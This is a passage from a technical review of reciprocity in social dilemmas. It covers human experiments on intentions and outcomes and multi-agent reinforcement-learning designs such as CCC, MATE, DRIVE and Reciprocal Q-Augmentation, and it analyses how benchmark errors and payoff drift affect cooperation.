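Charness and Levine (2004), in *The Road to Hell* (published in 2007 as *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*), asked a similar question and got nearly the opposite answer. In their experiment, 244 students played firms and workers. A firm chose a wage of $4 or $8, and a coin flip then raised or lowered it by $2. The worker, who knew both the firm's choice and the result of the flip, could pay $1 to raise or lower the firm's payoff by $4.

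A worker could therefore end up with $6 in two ways, from a stingy firm and good luck or from a generous firm and bad luck. In the second treatment, the firm gained whatever the worker lost through the coin flip, so the firm ended up with $8 in both cases. If only results mattered, workers would treat the two firms alike.

| Firm's choice | Coin flip | Worker has | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
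|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Bad | $2 | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | Good | $6 | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | Bad | $6 | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | Good | $10 | 5% | 58% |

Workers with $6 punished stingy firms 40% of the time and generous ones 9% of the time. Luck had almost no effect on punishment but a large effect on rewards. Workers rewarded a generous firm far more often when the coin flip had also favored them at the firm's expense. In the first treatment, where the coin flip didn't affect the firm's payoff, luck had a smaller effect on rewards.

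Part of the contrast with the dice game may arise because choosing a die changed the other player's expected payoff less than choosing a wage did, and so was a weaker sign of goodwill. In Charness and Levine's experiment, the firm's choice and the coin toss could each change the wage by $4. In the dice game, a fair result gave the responder $5 more than a selfish one, but choosing the fair die over the selfish die raised the responder's expected share by only $2.50, assuming that the fair die gave each of the two unequal results one time in six.

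The procedures also differed. Workers paid to respond and did so after learning what had happened, whereas responders in the dice game paid nothing and filled in a worksheet beforehand. Charness and Levine flipped a coin in front of each worker, which may have made it easier to separate luck from the firm's choice.

Even the description of a chance event can affect how people judge a bad outcome. In a small online study, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015, *It's the thought that counts*) asked 96 people how intentional a bad outcome was when the player had chosen to cooperate. Some read that an error had changed the player's move, and others read that the player had chosen between two lotteries. The average rating was 2.3 out of 7 for the error and 3.3 for the lottery.

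### Punishing a partner or leaving

Results seem to matter more when people decide whether to punish a partner than when they decide whether to keep one. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) used a two-dice version of the game with $4 at stake. The fair die gave an even split two-thirds of the time, and the selfish die did so one-third of the time. Some responders could raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $2, while others could only choose whether to play the next round with the same roller or a new one.

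| | Responders | Reacted to the die | Reacted to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could punish or reward | 31 | 14 | 14 |
| Could stay or leave | 31 | 24 | 8 |

Some responders reacted to both the result and the intention. Of those who could punish or reward, 12 reacted to neither, mostly because they always gave the roller the full $2. Among responders who reacted to at least one, 74% of the first group and 29% of the second reacted to the result.

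Martin and Cushman suggest that leaving a partner and punishing one serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to leave needs to predict how the partner will behave, and the partner's choice of die is a better guide to that than the result of the roll. Punishment can teach a partner to avoid a harmful result, even an unintended one. In this experiment, though, it had little to teach a roller who had picked the fair die, because that roller couldn't have done any better. Martin and Cushman explain the punishment as a habit that is useful in ordinary life but sometimes misfires.

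A CCC agent can't leave its partner, so its defection is closer to punishment than to leaving. But Martin and Cushman's main experiment didn't include punishment within a continuing relationship. In a pilot where responders faced the same roller for a second round, they hardly ever punished or rewarded. In interviews afterwards, they said they feared retaliation.

### Repeated games with accidental moves

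Experiments with repeated play are more relevant to CCC. Rand and colleagues studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the computer reversed one move in eight. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In some sessions players saw both the partner's intended move and the actual one, and in others they saw only the actual move. A third set had no reversals.

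The experiment used two sets of payoffs. In both, players earned 0 points for mutual defection and lost 2 for cooperating with a defector. When returns to cooperation were low, players earned 1 point for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. When returns were high, they earned 6 and 8. The table shows the share of cooperative moves in the last four games of each session.

| | Low returns | High returns |
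|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 49% | 78% |
| Reversals, intended moves shown | 60% | 75% |
| Reversals, intended moves hidden | 32% | 59% |

Showing the intended moves brought cooperation back to about the level of a game without accidents. (The comparison isn't a perfectly clean one, because Rand and colleagues took the hidden-move data and some of the no-reversal data from their earlier study.)

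When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players' next moves matched the intended one 82% of the time. With low returns, however, an estimated 15% of players were punitive: they held an accidental defection against the partner but gave no credit for accidental cooperation. With high returns, about 19% were tolerant and overlooked an attempted defection if the computer had turned it into cooperation.

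Rand and colleagues point out that in this game, unlike the single-round ones, a strategy based only on intentions can support the most profitable equilibrium. They think people's concern for intentions in single-round games may be a habit formed in repeated ones. Martin and Cushman, interpreting the same result, suggest that players treated the game as a decision about whether to continue the relationship, with defection as a way to withdraw. Both explanations predict close attention to intentions, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

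### Coping without the partner's intentions

The hidden-move sessions are closer to CCC's situation, and players in them became more patient. A partner who always tries to cooperate has about a 66% chance of defecting by accident at least once in eight rounds, so punishing every defection would soon end most good partnerships. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) found that successful strategies in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium were "lenient", meaning they didn't retaliate for a first defection. FORRT, an open-science group that catalogs replications, lists one replication of this study, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), and counts it as successful.

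Rand and colleagues estimated that, with high returns, 81% of cooperative strategies were lenient when intended moves were hidden, compared with 59% when they were shown and 47% when there were no accidents. Players also looked further back when intended moves were hidden. Only 43% of cooperative strategies relied on the previous round or less, compared with 81% when intended moves were shown.

This patience has much the same purpose as CCC's slack. The results also partly support Axelrod's original belief in being slow to anger, though the advantage over tit-for-tat was small. Against the estimated mix of opponents, a player who waited for two defections in a row would earn 29.6 points, a tit-for-tat player 29.0 and a constant defector 21.0. When returns were low, constant defection earned the most.

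Players can also tell each other what they meant to do. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players announce their intended moves in a repeated game with errors. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when those returns were low. A stated intention is therefore less reliable than an observed one.

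Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, varied how players learned their partners' past moves. Players saw the moves exactly, saw a shared noisy signal of them, or each saw a private noisy signal. The shared signal resembles the market price in Green and Porter's cartel, and the private signals are closer to those in Fishery.

People sustained cooperation in all three conditions, using more complex and lenient strategies when the information was noisy. This is encouraging for games like Fishery, because private signals could easily have led to a cycle of mistaken punishment. But the players in Aoyagi and colleagues' study received signals about their partner's moves, while a CCC agent has only its own rewards to judge its partner by.

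### How steadily people cooperate

Researchers often treat "conditional cooperators", people who cooperate only if others do, as a fixed type. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, tested this with 138 people in the United States, who played eight games online. In each game, one player moved first and the other responded. Participants stated what they would do in both roles and learned the results only at the end.

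Only 13% of participants responded to cooperation with cooperation, and to defection with defection, in all eight games. Another 13% always defected as second movers, and the remaining 74% changed their strategy at least once. They were less likely to reciprocate cooperation when they had more to gain by defecting, and more likely to when defecting would hurt the first mover more.

These changes don't have to mean that people are erratic. In a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person dislikes being ahead of others to a degree $\beta$. Let $R$ be the payoff from mutual cooperation, $T$ the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and $S$ what that cooperator is left with. The second mover then repays cooperation if

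$$\beta>\frac{T-R}{T-S}.$$

The right-hand side is between 0.17 and 0.24 in the four games with the smaller temptation, and between 0.38 and 0.48 in the other four. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.3 would therefore cooperate in half the games and defect in the other half without any change in preferences.

Evidence on whether conditional cooperation is stable over time is mixed. Gächter and colleagues describe one study in which half of the participants chose the same strategy three times over five months, and most of those were conditional cooperators. In two other studies, conditional cooperation declined as people repeated the game.

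CCC doesn't need to sort its partners into types. But its slack doesn't depend on how tempting defection is, and in these games temptation clearly affected how many people cooperated.

### What this means for a results-only rule

The experiments support the first part of Peysakhovich and Lerer's claim, that people use both results and intentions. How much weight people give each depends on the kind of response available, the payoffs and whether the relationship continues. The second part, that people often rely on results more than they should, is harder to establish, because responses in the original dice game were free and the players never met again, so no response earned the responder more than any other.

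In the repeated games, players lost very little by giving some weight to results. When returns were high and intended moves were shown, the tolerant version of tit-for-tat had an expected payoff of 37.5 points, compared with 37.7 for a version based only on intentions.

None of these experiments tested whether a results-only rule is worth building. People use intentions when they can see them, but judging by results may still make sense when intentions are hidden. The dice game doesn't support CCC either, because its responders reacted to a single roll. If someone watched repeated rolls of one die in Martin and Cushman's version and called the die fair when most of the splits were even, they would be wrong 33% of the time after one roll, 14% after nine and 6% after 21. The repeated laboratory games lasted only about eight rounds, and in risky Pong even 1,000 steps were often too few.

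A direct test would have people play Fishery with a CCC agent while seeing only their own side of the lake. Whether they cooperated would depend partly on whether they could work out what the agent was responding to.

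## Later agents that compare experience with a learned expectation

CCC and amTFT both prepare two policies in advance and then switch between them. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) pointed out several limits of this approach: cooperation often comes in degrees, many dilemmas involve more than two players, and both rules train their cooperative policy on the partner's rewards, which an agent outside a simulator may not know. They proposed an agent that learns to reciprocate while it plays. Several later designs do this too, judging partners against a prediction learned from experience instead of a simulated total.

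### A network that measures niceness

Eccles and colleagues train two kinds of agent together. An *innovator* is an ordinary selfish learner. An *imitator* also learns from its own rewards, but it receives a penalty when it treats the innovator better or worse than the innovator treats it.

To measure this, the imitator trains a *niceness network*, which makes two predictions of the imitator's own future reward. The first, $V$, depends only on the innovator's situation $s_t$. The second, $Q$, also takes the innovator's action $a_t$ into account. The niceness of the action is the difference:

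$$n_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t).$$

The imitator adds up these scores over time, giving older ones less weight. It uses the same network to score its own actions, as if the innovator had taken them. Its penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two totals.

If the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins in Coins and the imitator's predicted reward drops from 4 to 3, the action has a niceness of −1. If older scores shrink by a tenth at every step, the innovator's total is still about −0.59 five steps later. An imitator whose own total is zero receives a penalty of 0.59², or about 0.35, at that step (before scaling). The imitator can reduce the penalty by taking one of the innovator's coins.

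The network learns only from the innovator's actions but also has to score the imitator's, so its estimates are least reliable when the two agents behave differently. In Cleanup, for example, players pick apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. If the innovator has hardly ever cleaned, the network has been trained on little data about what cleaning is worth, and its score for an imitator that cleans is close to a guess.

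Eccles and colleagues added a second penalty that discourages the imitator from doing things the innovator rarely does. In Cleanup, this penalty alone produced no more cooperation than selfish learning. The niceness score alone worked in some training runs but not in others, and using both was more reliable. The likely drawback is that an imitator will seldom be the first to try a new way of cooperating.

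In Coins, the pair earned more than two selfish learners but fell short of the near-perfect cooperation that amTFT achieved. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT did better because switching between two distinct policies gives the partner a clearer signal. Their own method has the advantage in larger groups. In Cleanup, one innovator playing with four imitators learned to lead them on regular trips to the river. When copies of that innovator continued training without imitators, they soon cleaned and earned less.

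### When the expectation follows the partner

CCC's benchmark is the payoff expected from cooperation, while the niceness network's is what the imitator can expect from this particular innovator, given how the innovator usually behaves. If the predictions are accurate, the innovator's average niceness is zero whatever its policy, because $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions it usually takes. An innovator that always takes the other player's coins is therefore rated neutral. The imitator can still learn to respond, because leaving the innovator's coins alone would give the imitator a positive niceness score, and it avoids the penalty by matching the innovator's score of zero.

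*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes related agents called Reciprocators. A Reciprocator estimates how much each player's action changes the other's expected reward, compared with the acting player's usual behavior. It keeps a balance of its partner's effects on it minus its own effects on its partner. It earns extra reward for helping its partner when the balance is positive and for harming its partner when the balance is negative.

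Zhou and colleagues tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two ordinary learners playing each other lost 1.98 points each. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner lost 1.06 and the Reciprocator lost 1.03.

Those figures come from agents that learned from exact expected payoffs. When the agents learned from sampled games instead, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once its partner cooperated predictably, cooperation no longer counted as a favor, and the balance stopped growing. The Reciprocator's ordinary reward then mattered more, so it began to exploit its partner. The partner responded by defecting more often, which eventually pushed the Reciprocator back toward cooperation.

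Zhou and colleagues update the estimate of usual behavior slowly, using records of earlier games. If the estimate depended only on the latest game, an opponent could easily manipulate it by changing its own behavior.

### Tokens for a situation no worse than expected

Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) lets agents send each other small rewards called tokens. As Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an exchange follows every step of the game:

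1. Each agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends a token, usually worth 1 point, to every agent in its neighborhood.
2. An agent that receives a token adds it to its own reward and repeats the check. If the result is at least as good as expected, it replies with +1, and otherwise with −1.
3. Each agent adds the largest token it was offered and the lowest reply it got to its reward from the game, and learns from the sum.

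If a player in Coins takes a coin of another player's color and sends out a token of 1, the token doesn't make up for the 2 points the victim lost, so the victim replies with −1. This cancels the point the thief got for the coin.

Phan and colleagues compared two versions of the check. One uses raw rewards and the other uses a learned value function:

$$r_t-\bar r_t\ge 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\ge 0.$$

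Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward at this step and $\bar r_t$ is its average reward so far. $V$ is the future reward it expects from its current position, and γ is the weight it gives to the next step compared with this one. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) describes the second quantity as "surprise relative to the agent's own expectation".

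The difference matters on the many steps when nobody earns anything. An agent that has averaged 0.1 points a step fails the raw-reward check on every such step, even if it is walking toward a coin of its own color. If a step toward the coin raises $V$ from 4.0 to 4.3 and γ is 0.95, the second check gives 0.95 × 4.3 − 4.0, or about 0.09, so the agent passes.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using the value function reached one of the highest joint payoffs of any method tested, while agents using raw rewards ended in mutual defection. In Coins, agents using raw rewards barely distinguished their own coins from other players'. Phan and colleagues attribute these failures to the short-sightedness of the raw-reward check. CCC also relies on raw rewards, but it compares their long-run total with the total expected from cooperation. MATE's raw-reward check compares the reward from a single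 step with the agent's own past average, which is a poor guide to the reward cooperation would have produced.

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, repeated the comparison with agents that use simulated quantum circuits in place of ordinary neural networks. Both players cooperated in over 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they used the value function. As in the earlier study, they cooperated less with raw rewards, but cooperation leveled off at a moderate rate instead of collapsing as it had before.

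MATE doesn't require agents to see one another's actions, but they must exchange messages and count tokens as reward. When one agent in a four-player version of Coins ignored the exchange entirely, cooperation fell, though it stayed above the level of ordinary selfish learners. One such agent made no difference among 12 players harvesting apples, where agents exchanged tokens only with those nearby. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that tokens add reward from outside the original game and so change the game. CCC punishes only through moves in the game, so it can affect a partner that never agreed to an exchange.

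Another weakness is the token's fixed size, which later designs adjust during learning. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) derives the size from the agents' value functions, while agents in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) exchange differences in reward instead. Mizuno and colleagues base the token's size on changes in how well an agent and its neighbors are doing. In four-player Coins, their agents earned about 50% more than agents with a fixed token of 1, but only slightly more than agents with a hand-tuned token of 1.5.

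### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri and colleagues' Reciprocal Q-Augmentation is closer to CCC in structure. The agent switches between the cooperative and hostile policies described earlier. It learns both policies by estimating its partner's rewards instead of seeing them.

The switching rule relies on a learned function $Q$, which predicts the agent's own long-run reward from the state and both players' actions. After each step, the agent calculates a shortfall:

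$$\delta_t=\sum_b \pi^C(b\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t,b)-Q(s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action, $b_t$ is the partner's, and $\pi^C(b\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent's own cooperative policy would choose action $b$. The first term is the reward the agent would expect with a partner who followed that policy, and the second is what it expects after the partner's actual move. (Morri and colleagues write the formula with a version of $Q$ that includes the estimate of the partner's reward, but the estimate appears in both terms and cancels out.)

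The agent adds each shortfall to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\delta_t).$$

When the sum exceeds a limit, the agent follows its hostile policy for $K$ steps without judging its partner, then resets the sum to zero and cooperates again.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments pays a lone defector 4 points instead of 5, and the other payoffs are standard. A simple example of the rule ignores effects on later rounds and assumes that the limit is 5 and the cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time. A cooperating agent then has an expected payoff of 2.7 points a round.

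- If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 and the sum rises by 2.7. Two defections in a row bring it to 5.4 and trigger punishment.
- If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 and the sum falls by 0.3. Nine cooperative moves cancel one defection.

A partner can therefore defect in one round out of ten forever, the same rate at which the agent's own cooperative policy would defect. A partner that defects twice in a row gains 2 points over cooperating, then loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection that follows. One round of punishment cancels the gain, and two or more leave the partner worse off than if it had cooperated.

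Morri and colleagues tested the rule against a learner using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, because PPO agents had cooperated least when they played copies of themselves. In one version, the agent using the rule trained its two policies in self-play beforehand and kept them fixed. In the other, it learned both policies while playing the PPO agent, with no advance training.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tests included the Stag Hunt, where hunting together earns the most but hunting alone loses a point, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Two players who name 10 earn 20 together, but either could earn 11 by naming 9 instead. The table shows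 joint payoffs per round at the end of training.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO with fixed policies | PPO with learning policies | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The switching rule is essential in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that always followed its cooperative policy earned 0.7 points a round, while its PPO partner, which had learned to exploit it, earned 3.7. With switching, the two players together earned almost the maximum, which is possible only if both nearly always cooperate.

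The evidence from the Traveler's Dilemma is weaker. The result for the learning version varies by about 3 points either way and the result for two PPO agents by 4, so the ranges overlap. All of these figures also come from the last five episodes of training, after the PPO agent had many games to adapt. They don't show how the agent would do in a single game with a stranger, which is the problem CCC addresses.

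Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned a joint reward of 14, a PPO agent paired with a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent paired with an always-cooperative agent earned 18. This ranking is uncertain because there were five runs with spreads of 2 to 5 points, but switching clearly lacked the advantage it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

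The switching agent had learned to punish by zapping. It tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 31,000 for the always-cooperative agent. A zapped partner can't clean the river, so fewer apples grow for either player. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment helps less when the main problem is dividing up the work.

### What each agent has to observe

These designs differ in whether an agent judges the rewards it has received or the actions it has seen.

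| Design | What the agent compares | Response | Needs the partner's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | Its total reward with the expected total from cooperation | Switches policy | No |
| Niceness network | Its predicted reward before and after taking account of the partner's action | Learns to be equally nice | Yes |
| Reciprocator | The effect of each player's action with that of its usual behavior | Learns to return help or harm | Yes |
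| MATE, raw reward | Its latest reward with its average | Sends tokens | No |
| MATE, value function | Its latest reward and new prospects with its earlier prediction | Sends tokens | No |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Its predicted reward after the partner's move with that from a cooperative partner | Defects for $K$ steps | Yes |

Only CCC and the raw-reward version of MATE base their judgments on realized rewards alone. The value-function version of MATE adds a prediction, but one based on the agent's own observations. The other three designs score the partner's actions by their predicted effects, as amTFT does, so they lack CCC's advantage when those actions are hidden. In Fishery, they could not score a partner's catch of a young fish on the far side of the lake. In risky Pong, they should do better than CCC against defectors, as amTFT did.

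Researchers have found it easier to do without the partner's rewards than without its actions. In two of the three games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents that estimated one another's rewards did as well as agents that saw the true ones, but the estimating agents still had to see one another's observations and actions during training. Eccles and colleagues suggest that imitators could learn to infer an innovator's situation and actions, but leave this to later work.

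MATE could be used in Fishery if the two agents could send messages across the lake. But an agent that had always played with a greedy partner would learn to expect few mature fish, so a poor catch would no longer fall short of its expectations. A CCC agent would still compare its catch with what cooperation should have produced.

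## What happens when the benchmark is wrong or drifts

A CCC agent's benchmark is an estimate that stays fixed during play. It can be wrong from the start, or become wrong later if the game or the partners change.

### Errors in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The effect of a wrong benchmark follows from the standard payoffs, though Peysakhovich and Lerer don't calculate it. With alpha at 0.05, the threshold should be 2.85. If the agent overestimates the cooperative payoff by 10%, its threshold is also 10% too high.

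| Estimate of the cooperative payoff | Threshold | How often the agent defects on a partner who always cooperates | How often a partner can defect without a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 2.28 | Never | 24% of rounds |
| 10% too low | 2.57 | Never | 14.5% |
| Correct | 2.85 | Never | 5% |
| 3% too high | 2.94 | Never | 2% |
| 10% too high | 3.14 | 7% of rounds | Not at all |
| 20% too high | 3.42 | 21% of rounds | Not at all |

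An estimate just over 5% too high raises the threshold above 3, more than two cooperators can average. If the partner always cooperates, the agent can still reach the threshold by sometimes defecting, which earns it 5 points instead of 3. With an estimate 10% too high, the agent defects in about 7% of rounds and averages 3.14, while the partner averages 2.80.

The result is much worse when the partner also uses CCC. Suppose agent A's estimate is 10% too high and agent B's is correct. The table shows each agent's total after each round, with its threshold in brackets.

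| Round | A | B | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 (3.14) | 3 (2.85) |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 8 (6.27) | 3 (5.70) |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 8 (9.41) | 8 (8.55) |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 9 (12.54) | 9 (11.40) |

From round 4 on, each agent earns 1 point a round while its threshold rises by about 3, so neither cooperates again. If both estimates are 10% too high, the agents start defecting in round 2.

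A smaller error can make cooperation collapse in the same way. If A's estimate were 7% too high, A would need to defect in only 2.5% of rounds over a long game, which is within the 5% that B tolerates. But A first defects in round 2, before B has built up enough slack to overlook it.

An estimate that is too low has the same effect as a larger alpha. If the estimate is 10% too low, a partner who defects as often as it can without provoking a response earns 3.29 points a round and leaves the agent with 2.57. The agent's loss of 0.43 points is far smaller than the fall from 3 points to 1 when two CCC agents get stuck in mutual defection. A designer who is unsure of the benchmark should therefore lean toward a low estimate in this game.

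Other games may allow less error. The threshold exceeds the true cooperative payoff rate when the agent overestimates that rate by more than

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(\rho_{CC}-\rho_{CD}).$$

In the standard game this limit is 0.16 points, or about 5% of the cooperative payoff. In the earlier example with noisy rewards, cooperation earns 0.6 points a step with a cooperator and 0.3 with a defector, so the limit is 0.016 points, or under 3%. The less a defector hurts the agent, the more accurate the benchmark has to be. With alpha at 0.05, an error in $\rho_{CD}$, the payoff rate from cooperating with a defector, moves the threshold only one-nineteenth as much as an equal error in $\rho_{CC}$.

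### Why small errors matter in long games

A constant error per step in the benchmark adds up in proportion to the length of the game, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of the length. In the noisy game, the cooperative totals have a standard deviation of 5 points after 100 steps. If the simulator overstates the payoff from mutual cooperation by 0.05 points a step, the benchmark is 50 points too high after 1,000 steps, when the standard deviation is about 16. After 10,000 steps, the benchmark is 500 points too high and the standard deviation is 50.

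The percentile in the practical threshold hides this error at first. The next table shows the share of fully cooperative games in which the agent's total would be below the threshold at a given step. It assumes that luck follows a bell curve, with *q* at 0.1 and alpha at 0.05.

| Step | Correct benchmark | Benchmark 0.05 a step too high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | Almost all |

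A longer game makes it easier to recognize a cooperator when the benchmark is correct, but with the inflated benchmark, the agent becomes nearly certain to punish a cooperator as the game gets longer. A short test could miss this problem, since an agent that cooperates well for 100 steps may still fail over 1,000.

Running more simulated games wouldn't remove the 50-point error, because every simulated game would contain it. It would only reduce sampling error, which moves the tenth percentile by about 5 points after 1,000 steps with 32 games and would move it by about half a point with 3,200.

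### Learned predictions in place of simulated games

A designer could train a neural network to predict payoffs instead of running simulated games. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this for amTFT and described two difficulties.

The first is that bias accumulates in amTFT's running debit of the partner's gains. Suppose the partner in Coins often takes a different but equally good route to its own coins. The true gain is zero, but a network that overstates it by 0.02 points would add 0.02 to the debit each time. An agent that punished at a debit of 1 point would punish this partner after about 50 harmless steps. (Both figures are invented.) A higher limit would allow for more bias but also let a real defector gain more before the agent responded.

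The network also has to be accurate for actions that cooperators never take. Two cooperators in Coins never pick up each other's coins. This is the action that matters most, but a network trained only on their games has no examples of it, so its prediction for that action is the least reliable.

Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with the second problem by adding a training step:

1. They finished training the selfish and cooperative policies and kept the cooperative policy fixed.
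2. One player followed this policy throughout, while the other followed a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random behavior.
3. The network learned from these games what each action would be worth if the players cooperated afterward, even though the second player often did something else next.

The resulting network was accurate enough to maintain cooperation in Coins, but simulated games worked better. This is probably because a simulation starts from the actual position and tries the actual action instead of generalizing from similar positions. If the simulated games are numerous and long enough, their average approaches the correct value. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest combining the two methods in more complex games.

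A CCC agent with a learned benchmark would have more trouble with accumulating errors than with unfamiliar situations. It needs only the total reward that two pairs of policies would produce, so a network trained on games between those pairs would see the relevant situations. But small errors in the predicted reward per step would still add up over a long game.

Simulated games can also be inaccurate because they estimate payoffs in the simulator's version of the game, which may no longer match the real one. Extra training or computation doesn't remove this mismatch, or drift. It can grow if payoffs change after training or if the agent meets partners who cooperate differently. If the agent updates its benchmark from experience to keep up, that can also cause drift.

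### When payoffs change after training

Prices rise and fall, sensors wear out, and rewards in a simulator rarely match those outside it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* presents a method called DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) for situations where the size of the rewards changes but the dilemma stays the same. Like MATE, it has agents exchange messages after each step and learn from adjusted rewards:

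1. An agent whose latest reward and new prospects are at least as good as it predicted sends the amount of its reward to its neighbors.
2. Each neighbor subtracts this amount from its own average reward in the current training period and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbor subtracts it from its own. With several neighbors, only the lowest difference counts.

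If A keeps defecting while B cooperates in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, A reports a reward of 5, and B, whose average is 0, replies with −5. A then learns from a reward of 0 and B from a reward of 5, the reverse of what they earned. If both cooperate, the difference between the reported reward and the average is zero, and each learns from the 3 points it earned. With these adjusted rewards, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the partner does.

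The exchange works at any scale. If every payoff is ten times as large, the difference is too, and if every payoff rises by the same amount, the difference stays the same. A fixed token doesn't adjust. MATE needs a token of at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice with the standard payoffs, and at least 10 with payoffs ten times as large.

DRIVE's designers compared it with MATE and two other methods. In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent learns how much to pay the others. In inequity aversion, an agent's reward falls when its payoff differs from other agents' payoffs. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest, in which 12 players pick apples that grow back only if enough are left. Each method had 20 training runs of 4,000 periods, with ten games in each period. The designers changed the rewards in four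 ways:

- **Linear increase:** rewards grew steadily to five times their original size.
- **Exponential decay:** rewards shrank to about 2% of their original size.
- **Stepwise increase:** rewards started at ten times their original size, and the multiple rose by one every 1,000 periods.
- **Damped cosine:** rewards repeatedly shrank to almost nothing and recovered, with lower peaks each time.

| Method | Effect of the changes on cooperation |
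|---|---|
| DRIVE | Little effect, apart from brief dips under the damped cosine |
| MATE, token of 1 | Clearly less cooperation in every case except the linear increase in Harvest |
| LIO | No clear effect in four-player Coins, but clearly less cooperation in the other games |
| Inequity aversion | Affected in both versions of Coins, where it never did better than ordinary learners |

Cooperation among DRIVE agents dipped when the rewards were so close to zero that the players hardly had a dilemma left, but it soon recovered. MATE agents didn't recover from similar dips, and in some cases they cooperated less than ordinary learners. The reward changes didn't affect the ordinary learners, which rescaled their total rewards in every period before learning from them, but these learners cooperated less than DRIVE agents.

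MATE's losses are partly due to the test's design, because a token of 1 is too small once rewards are ten times as large. The results are still good evidence that a method can cooperate well at one scale of rewards and fail at another. When rewards were left unchanged, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in Coins and slightly better in Harvest.

DRIVE depends on truthful messages. If a defector doesn't report its high reward, or its victim's reply gets lost, the defector keeps its full 5 points. A false reply can also penalize an agent that has cooperated. According to the paper, an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying silent, but in the two-player example a silent defector keeps all 5 points, while an honest one gets the victim's payoff. Larger groups are safer against defectors that report their rewards, because a single honest reply is enough to penalize them, but no group can penalize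 a defector that never reports.

The proof and experiments also assume that every agent's rewards change in the same way. If a worn sensor registered only half of one agent's reward, that agent's partner would appear to earn twice as much and would be penalized for cooperating.

The DRIVE experiments didn't include CCC, and Peysakhovich and Lerer kept expected rewards constant in their own tests, even in risky Pong. But under the CCC rule, falling payoffs can end cooperation. Suppose payoffs in the standard game shrink by 0.1% a round and the threshold stays at 2.85. After about 100 rounds, two CCC agents that have always cooperated will have average payoffs below the threshold and will both defect for the rest of the game, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep cooperating.

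Agents can take a long time to respond to a sudden change in payoffs. If payoffs fall by 10% after 1,000 rounds of cooperation, each agent has 150 points of slack and loses 0.15 points per round, so they cooperate for another 1,000 rounds before either responds. If payoffs instead rise by 10%, a partner can eventually defect in almost 14% of rounds without triggering a response.

An amTFT agent would avoid this problem if every payoff changed by the same factor. It relies only on predictions, which would all be out of date by that factor, so its decisions wouldn't change.

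A designer who knows about such a change can correct a CCC agent by putting the new rewards into the simulator and recalculating the threshold. The cooperative policy can stay the same, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy earns the most. If the designer doesn't know about the change, the agent needs other information, such as the comparison of both players' rewards that Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested. DRIVE agents get that information from messages, but a CCC agent in Fishery has no way to exchange them.

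### When partners cooperate differently

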